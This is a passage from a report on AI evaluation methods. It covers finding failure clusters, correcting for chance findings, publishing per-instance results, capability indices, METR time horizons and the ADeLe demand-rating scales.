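For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, failures on existing benchmarks formed 2 clusters, while the search produced 11. For Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were 4 and 19. Each test question cost less than ten cents on average. However, 37% of the Llama failures that the search found fitted no cluster, compared with 61% and 77% for two earlier search methods.

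DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of the questions that the search developed from the MMLU benchmark. As with Humanity's First Exam, this rate is a poor guide to how often the model fails in ordinary use. Huang and colleagues restricted the search to questions with checkable answers, so it would not find weaknesses in tasks such as giving advice.

### When chance looks like a cluster

A method that examines many groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a system solves 80% of mazes of every kind, and an evaluator divides the mazes into 100 groups of 25. The worst group will typically show a success rate of about 60%, even though the system is no worse at those mazes than at the others.

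This problem remains if the evaluator runs a separate statistical test on each group. If 100 groups have nothing wrong with them, the evaluator should expect about five false alarms from tests at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show how this can happen with real data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer questions from LongBench v2, a test of reading comprehension, and divided the questions into a set for finding weaknesses and a set for checking them. They compared error rates for 34 features, such as the length of the text. In the first set, 20 features showed a difference of at least 10 percentage points.

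Only one of the 20, the density of phrases that name things, was statistically significant at the 5% level. With 34 tests, chance alone would produce 1.7 such results on average. The difference in error rate was 36 points in the first set and 5 points in the second. Repantis and colleagues caution that this does not prove the true difference is zero.

The most direct way to weed out false alarms is to retest the flagged groups on new instances, as they did. If five of the groups are false alarms and each is retested at the 5% level, on average only 0.25 of them will be flagged again. The new instances must not be used to choose the groups or the thresholds.

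Another remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so with 100 groups each one is tested at 0.05%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, but makes real weaknesses easier to miss. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to limit the expected share of false findings, say to 10%. The evaluator ranks the p-values (the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing were wrong) from smallest to largest. With 100 groups, the limit is 0.001 for the smallest, 0.002 for the second, and so on. The evaluator finds the last p-value that meets its limit, then flags that group and all those ranked before it.

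An evaluator can also estimate what chance would produce by shuffling the results among the instances, but must then repeat the whole search on the shuffled data. Saban tested the clusters in *FailureScope* by shuffling each model's results 1,000 times, and the real data always fitted the clusters better. But Saban kept the clusters from the real data instead of forming new ones from each shuffle, so the shuffled data were bound to fit worse. The successful predictions for models left out of the clustering are better evidence that the clusters are real.

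The easiest protection against chance findings is to name a few important features before looking at the results. Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of branches their tree method tests, and suggest allowing for this when choosing the success threshold. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about a particular branch should therefore retest it on new questions.

All these precautions require more data. Suppose a feature divides the instances into halves with error rates of 40% and 55%. An evaluator who tests only that feature needs about 170 instances in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 100 candidate features and a Bonferroni correction, the evaluator needs about 400 in each half.

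Small studies can therefore miss large weaknesses, and finding no cluster in a few hundred instances is weak evidence that there is none. In simulations with 75 questions for finding groups and 75 for checking them, Repantis and colleagues' method confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 37 points for the method to confirm it 80% of the time.

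Strong effects are easier to confirm. In another experiment, Haiku had to find codes by following links between tables. It failed 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. The method confirmed six features, but five of them described variations on the long chain, so an evaluator who counted them as separate weaknesses would have exaggerated the problem.

### Why the individual results matter

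Nobody can break down a score after publication without the results on individual instances. In their article in *Science*, Burnell and colleagues recommend four practices:

- Report results by features that might affect performance, and explain how any averages combine them.
- Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label each instance.
- Publish every recorded result for each system on each instance, such as success, response time and the steps taken.
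- Publish information about each test instance, including its labels and features.

A 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. Researchers had little incentive to prepare the data for others, and some feared that later analyses would expose flaws in their systems or that rivals would publish first. The HELM team released its per-instance results, which shows that large projects can do it.

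Published results are useful even without labelled features, because other researchers can add the labels later. Saban took the results for 12 of the 18 models from the archive of a public leaderboard and did not have to run those models again.

Sharing evaluation results had become easier by 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes Every Eval Ever, a common format and public repository for aggregate scores and per-instance results. It includes converters for the output of HELM and other widely used evaluation software, so researchers don't have to reformat their results by hand.

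Published scores are still poorly documented. Reuel and colleagues examined more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Without the settings, a researcher who finds a failure cluster in someone else's results may be unable to check it on new instances.

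Government evaluators have also published advice. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the international AAIMES Network, recommends that evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test, the exact system and settings, the uncertainty in the results and any conflicts of interest. It favours openness by default but does not specifically ask for per-instance results, so an evaluator could follow it in full and still publish only an average with a confidence interval.

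### Leaked questions and the cost of labels

Publishing test questions can ruin a benchmark, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident. The AAIMES Network therefore recommends withholding a large proportion of a test set. Withholding only a few questions is not enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data.

The objection applies much more to the questions than to the results. An evaluator can publish an identification number, the labelled features and a pass or fail for each instance without revealing the question. Others could then break down the results by feature, draw an instance map or group the questions by which models fail them. But they could not read the questions in a cluster to see what those questions share, and the models' full answers might have to stay private too, since an answer often reveals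 the question.

Independent evaluators with access to the private questions can do the remaining work. The network suggests that its member organisations could keep such datasets and run the tests. Private questions can also serve as the fresh instances needed to check a suspected cluster, provided nobody used them to find it.

The other objection is that labelling takes too much work. Burnell and colleagues accept that it takes time and expertise, and say that evaluators should weigh this effort against the possible consequences of a failure. Some tasks take almost no extra work to label. For example, a program that generates mazes can record each maze's size, loops and route length. A language model can label questions, as in the skill tree, but someone then has to check a sample of the labels.

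People can also label only the most informative instances. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in detecting toxic comments, where a group might be comments about a particular demographic. With their method, a person labels the comments whose group membership is most uncertain. For several groups, it reached competitive accuracy with 2–10% of the labels, or 200 to 1,000 labels per group for 10,000 comments. The researchers tested it on groups that people had already defined, so it reduces the labeling needed for a known kind of group but may help less with one that nobody has thought of.

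## What can be reported in place of a single score

A full breakdown by features can include dozens of numbers, but most people choosing between AI systems want only a few. One way to compare possible reports is by how well each predicts the system's result on an instance it has not yet tried.

The mean does badly on this test because it assigns every instance the same chance of success. For example, DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* points out that this figure does not show which problems the model is likely to fail, even if one is known to be much harder than another.

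### One number that allows for difficulty

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one figure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which applies the logistic formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. From published scores, Epoch estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Readers can then compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

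An index value also converts back into expected scores. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes. A model with an index of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and one with an index of 150 should score 59% and 72%.

The index can therefore predict a model's score on a benchmark it hasn't been run on, as long as other models have. But the formula contains nothing about individual instances, so a predicted score of 72% is also a mean and doesn't show which instances the model would fail.

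METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that applies to single problems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's "tasks" are individual pieces of work, mostly in software, which this report calls instances.

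METR first estimates how long each piece of work takes an expert. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then runs each model about eight times on each one and fits a logistic curve to the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the human time, h is the horizon and β is the steepness. If h is 16 hours and β is 0.55, the model has a 50% chance on a 16-hour job, an 80% chance on one of about 2.8 hours and a 96% chance on one of 15 minutes.

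METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates that time horizons have doubled every seven months, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but are getting harder to measure.

The time horizon does better than the mean on the prediction test, because anyone who can estimate how long a job would take an expert can read its chance of success off the curve. But the curve can hide order violations. The table shows two invented agents that each attempt 100 jobs of every length.

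| Time a human expert needs | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 100% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 95% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 60% |
| 64 hours | 25% | 5% |
| 50% horizon from the fitted curve | 16 hours | 16 hours |

The second agent fails 24 of the shortest jobs and none of the one-hour jobs, yet both agents get exactly the same curve. For a given set of jobs, a logistic fit uses only two totals from the results: the number of jobs solved and the sum of the logarithms of their lengths. Both totals are the same for the two agents, which each solve 336 jobs. Anyone relying on the curve would expect the second agent to succeed on 96% of 15-minute jobs.

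The horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that modelling choices matter more as models come to solve most of the existing problems.

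A prediction based on length is the same for two jobs of equal length, even if one needs a kind of work the model does badly. In 2025, METR looked at areas outside software, such as self-driving, because AI capabilities vary greatly between types of task. METR's latest update also includes work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

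In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. Much of this criticism concerns extrapolations from METR's chart, and it does not undermine METR's measurements on its own problems. It is still a good reason not to apply a horizon measured on checkable problems to messier work.

### Why benchmark scores agree

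The best argument for a single number is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings of the same models on more than a dozen benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So if one model beats another at mathematics, there is good reason to expect it to be better at coding too.

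Some of this agreement reflects progress over time. The models with a METR time horizon range from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would put those two in the same order. Epoch notes that benchmarks may agree less when all the models were released within a short period.

Even a perfect rank correlation between two benchmarks would not rule out failure clusters. Suppose 20 models all fail every maze with a loop, and such mazes make up 5% of each benchmark. Each model's score is then 95% of its success rate on the other mazes, so the mazes with loops don't affect the ranking. If both benchmarks rank the models the same way on the other mazes, the rank correlation is 1, even though every model fails every maze with a loop.

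The clusters could also differ from model to model. A cluster that covers 5% of a benchmark can lower a score by at most five points, so it would seldom change the ranking of models whose scores range from 20% to 90%. The correlation shows that one number is useful for choosing between models, but it is little help in predicting which instances the chosen model will fail.

### Rating what each instance demands

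ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", replaces the single scale of difficulty with 18 scales. Lexin Zhou, who also led the 2024 study of additions and anagrams, published it with colleagues in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (*Nature*, April 2026).

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, rate how unusual an instance is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale has a rubric that describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three examples per level. For instance, a story about a child who looks for her marble where she left it, unaware that someone has moved it, may rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

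As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can solve an instance at level l. Almost everyone can solve one at level 1, one person in 100 at level 3, and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers have not yet calibrated the levels against a real population.

GPT-4o, a language model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. It gave one instance, a question about a 58-year-old man, a 5 for applied science, which includes medicine, and a 4 for natural science. The question got a 3 for verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and atypicality, and 2 or less on every other scale.

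The researchers next run a model on all the instances and draw its characteristic curve for each scale. An instance counts towards a curve only if none of its other demands is higher, so the question about the 58-year-old counts only towards the applied-science curve, at level 5. Without this rule, a model that lacked the medical knowledge might appear bad at arithmetic. The researchers then fit a logistic curve and take the area under it as the model's ability, which is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time.

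Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands predicts how likely the model is to meet them. In a simple version from the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, the logistic formula with a slope of 1 turns the gap between ability and demand on each scale into a chance of meeting that demand. A model with an ability of 4.3 on every scale would have a 33% chance for applied science, 57% for natural science and 99% on scales where the question's demand is zero.

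One way to combine these chances is to take their geometric mean, the 18th root of their product. Ignoring guessing, this gives 84% for the question about the 58-year-old. Another of the paper's examples, a question about population that demands no more than level 2 on any scale, gets 97%. The order is sensible, but if nobody can answer the first question without the medical knowledge, 84% is far too high, because averaging over 18 scales has hidden one serious weakness, much as averaging over instances does.

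The main predictor is a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose predictions are averaged. The researchers train a separate forest for each model on that model's successes and failures, using the 18 ratings and an estimate of how hard the answer is to guess as inputs. Once GPT-4o has rated a new instance, the forest can predict the model's result on it.

### How well the ratings predict success

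The researchers tested 15 language models and scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions that cannot distinguish successes from failures score 0.5. The figures are averages across the models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Basis of the prediction | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
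|---|---|---|---|
| The model's mean score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text of the question, read by a fine-tuned Llama model | about 0.84 | 0.79 | below 0.75 |
| All the ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Only atypicality, volume and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| All the ratings except those three | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better at separating successes from failures than a Llama model trained on the text of the questions, but they did better on tasks and benchmarks left out of the training data. Once GPT-4o had rated the instances, training and testing the forest took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, while the Llama predictor needed around 300 hours on a graphics processor.

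The forest's probabilities were also close to the observed success rates. The average gap was about one percentage point on familiar tasks, two on new tasks and four on new benchmarks. The Llama predictor's gap on familiar tasks was four points.

An AUROC of 0.75 still means that if someone picks one success and one failure at random from a new benchmark, the forest will give the failure the higher chance of success about a quarter of the time. Strong models can be harder to predict. With logistic regression instead of a forest, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.81 for GPT-4o but only 0.61 for OpenAI's more capable o1. The researchers say the collection has too few very hard instances to challenge the best models, and this shortage must be worse for the much stronger models of late 2026.

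Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for a general audience, reports that the method is about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be the AUROC for GPT-4o, 0.882, which does not mean that 88% of the predictions were correct.

### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark requires. If a benchmark is meant to measure an ability, its instances should cover a wide range of demands for that ability and make low demands on others. The researchers required an average level of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1 on the scale for the intended ability, and an average below 2 on the scales for abilities the benchmark was not meant to measure.

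None of the 20 benchmarks did well on both measures. MedCalcBench is presented as a test of medical calculation, but only its demand for attention, meaning finding the relevant details in a text, was both high enough and varied enough. A set of civil-service exam questions presented as a test of logical reasoning varied mainly in the knowledge it required. The exact cut-offs are a matter of choice, but the mismatch in these two cases is easy to see.

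Profiles can also explain why one model gets very different scores on tests with similar labels. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K problem requires levels 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, respectively, while the hard olympiad problems require about 4 and sometimes 5.

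The same model scored 59.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easy olympiad problems but much more scientific knowledge. Nearly equal scores can therefore come from different limitations in the model, which a developer would need to know about to raise both.

### Models of ability and predictors of failure

ADeLe estimates each ability from a separate curve. A Bayesian model can estimate several abilities at once and show how uncertain each estimate is. The *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* supplement describes one such method, which Burden and colleagues published in 2023 and tried on agents from the Animal-AI Olympics that have to navigate to a reward. The evaluator specifies how an agent's abilities and an instance's demands should combine to produce success,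 then infers the abilities from the results.

Suppose an agent's navigation ability is equally likely to be low, medium or high, and that these levels give it a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of reaching a reward 20 metres away. Before any test, its expected chance is 50%. If it reaches one such reward, Bayes' rule changes the probabilities of low, medium and high ability to 7%, 33% and 60%. Its expected chance on the next reward at that distance rises to 71%.

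When the model includes more than one ability, the instances have to vary in ways that help distinguish those abilities. An agent that misses a small, distant reward may have failed to see it or failed to reach it. Results on large distant rewards and small nearby ones help separate the two explanations. The model can also include a preference for one side of the arena, like the one Burnell and colleagues found in Sparklemotion. But an expert has to design the model for each kind of task, which makes this approach hard to extend to thousands of different questions.

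Other researchers skip the abilities and train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict when a system will fail. The fine-tuned Llama model in the table is one example. According to the same supplement, a small assessor in an earlier study screened questions before a larger language model ran, and rejected nearly half of those the larger model would have got wrong. To judge whether that is worthwhile, a user would also need to know what share of the questions the larger model would have got right was rejected. Another study predicted success on more than 100 tasks from BIG-bench better than the models' own confidence did.

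An assessor can be useful even when nobody understands how it makes its predictions, because a company can send the questions it flags to a person or another model. People are a poor substitute for an assessor, since in one test cited in the supplement, their guesses about which questions GPT-4 would get right were only slightly better than chance. But assessors that learn from the text of the questions tend to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions, where a warning would help most.

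### Is an ability more than a label?

A critic can object that "logical reasoning: 4.3" describes a calculation and not something inside the model. Naming a pattern in test results and then treating the name as a cause is called reification, and critics of intelligence testing have long complained about it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the related point that each measure of AI progress measures something related to capability but not identical to it, so equal steps on a scale may not be equal steps in capability.

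Studies that use statistical methods to derive abilities from test results lend this objection some support. Burnell and colleagues found three underlying factors in the results of a group of language models, while another team working at about the same time found only one. ADeLe's defenders reply that its scales avoid this problem because the researchers defined them in advance and calculate each model's abilities from its own results. They also argue that ratings that predict success on new benchmarks must reflect something real.

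The reply shows that the ratings contain useful information, but it doesn't establish that there are 18 separate abilities. The forest predicts success from the demands of the instances, without using the ability scores. With six of its 19 inputs, it reached an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks, close to its results with all 19.

The score for spatial reasoning is particularly doubtful. Among the instances where spatial reasoning was the highest demand, or tied for highest, success did not tend to fall as the rated demand rose. The fitted curves still slope downwards because the researchers assume that success reaches zero at level 20 and weight that assumption heavily in the fit. This makes the score look as well founded as the others, although the evidence for it is weaker.

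Changing one demand of a question at a time would give better evidence for an ability. If a model has a limit in logical reasoning, adding steps of logic to a question should lower its success, while adding the same amount of text without any logic should not. Until someone has run such tests for a scale, it is safest to treat its ability score as a summary that helps with prediction.

Another doubt is that GPT-4o, which rated the instances, might misjudge what a question requires. It was also one of the 15 models tested. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 instances by the same rubrics and discussed their larger disagreements. GPT-4o agreed with their final ratings at an average of 0.86 on an index where above 0.7 counts as good. DeepSeek-V3, from a different company, agreed with them almost as well (0.83), and its ratings led to similarly good predictions.

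This largely answers the doubt as far as prediction is concerned. It is weaker evidence that the scales measure what their names suggest, because the people who checked the ratings had also helped develop the method.

For failure clusters, the main objection is that the ratings can't reveal a cluster whose defining feature is missing from the rubrics. The earlier system solves 98% of mazes without loops and 10% of those with loops. If both kinds receive the same ratings, a predictor that uses only the ratings has to give every maze the same chance of being solved, 93.6%. Its predictions will match the overall success rate, so a check of average accuracy won't reveal the problem.

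The researchers acknowledge a similar problem with wording. Two near-identical phrasings of a question would normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers only one correctly. The rubrics don't yet cover images, but if they did, many of the variants in Humanity's First Exam would have the same problem.

ADeLe's designers reply that anyone can add more scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has extended the approach from abilities to propensities, or behavioural tendencies. But the objection stands, because an evaluator can add a scale only for a feature that someone has thought of.

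An evaluator can still use the predictor to search for clusters, by collecting the instances where it predicted success with high confidence but the system failed. This excludes failures that the known demands already explain, so there are fewer to examine. The evaluator can then use the methods for finding clusters to look for a feature that the remaining failures share.

This works only if the test keeps plenty of instances with similar ratings. Evaluators who want to save money may remove them. *Scales++* (2025) uses the rating scales to choose smaller test sets, and the ADeLe researchers offer a reduced collection of 6,179 instances, made by randomly removing 90% of the instances whose ratings closely resembled those of their neighbours. The ability profiles hardly changed, but an evaluator needs instances that look redundant on the known scales to discover an unknown feature.

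### Three additions to the mean

An evaluator who has no time for profiles can report a few figures alongside the mean. One is the worst-group score, which is the lowest success rate among a set of named groups. Others are the success rate at the easiest difficulty level and pass^k, the share of instances that the system solves on all of k attempts.

The table applies these to the three invented systems that each solve 80% of 500 mazes. One fails at random, one gets steadily worse as difficulty rises, and one fails every maze with a loop. The two groups are mazes with and without loops, and both are spread evenly over the five difficulty levels.

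| | Random slips | Steady decline | Failure cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Worst-group score | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Success at the easiest level | 80% | 98% | 80% |
| Solved on all of four attempts | 41% | 51% | 80% |

Changing the mix of groups can bring a system's overall success rate below its reported mean but not below its worst-group score, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates. In the 2017 tests by Buolamwini and Gebru, Face++ classified 90% of faces correctly overall and 65.5% of darker-skinned women, its worst group. If the rates within the four groups stay the same, no change in the mix of faces can push its accuracy below 65.5%.

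The guarantee from a worst-group score covers only the groups someone has named. A very small group can also score badly by chance, so evaluators should report the number of instances in each group as well. Developers should be careful about using the worst-group score as their only target, because a change that slightly helps the worst group could do much more harm everywhere else.

A system's success rate on the easiest instances is a quick check on whether people can trust it with simple ones. It would have distinguished the two agents with the same time horizon, which solved 96% and 76% of the shortest jobs. A strong claim requires many easy instances. A system that solves 300 randomly chosen ones without a mistake probably fails fewer than 1% of such instances, but one that solves only 30 without a mistake could still fail nearly 10%.

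The all-attempts figure shows whether someone can expect a system to repeat a success. It should be reported with the mean, because a system that always fails on the same instances gets a higher figure than one that fails at random. Of the three systems in the table, the one that never solves a maze with a loop scores highest on this measure.
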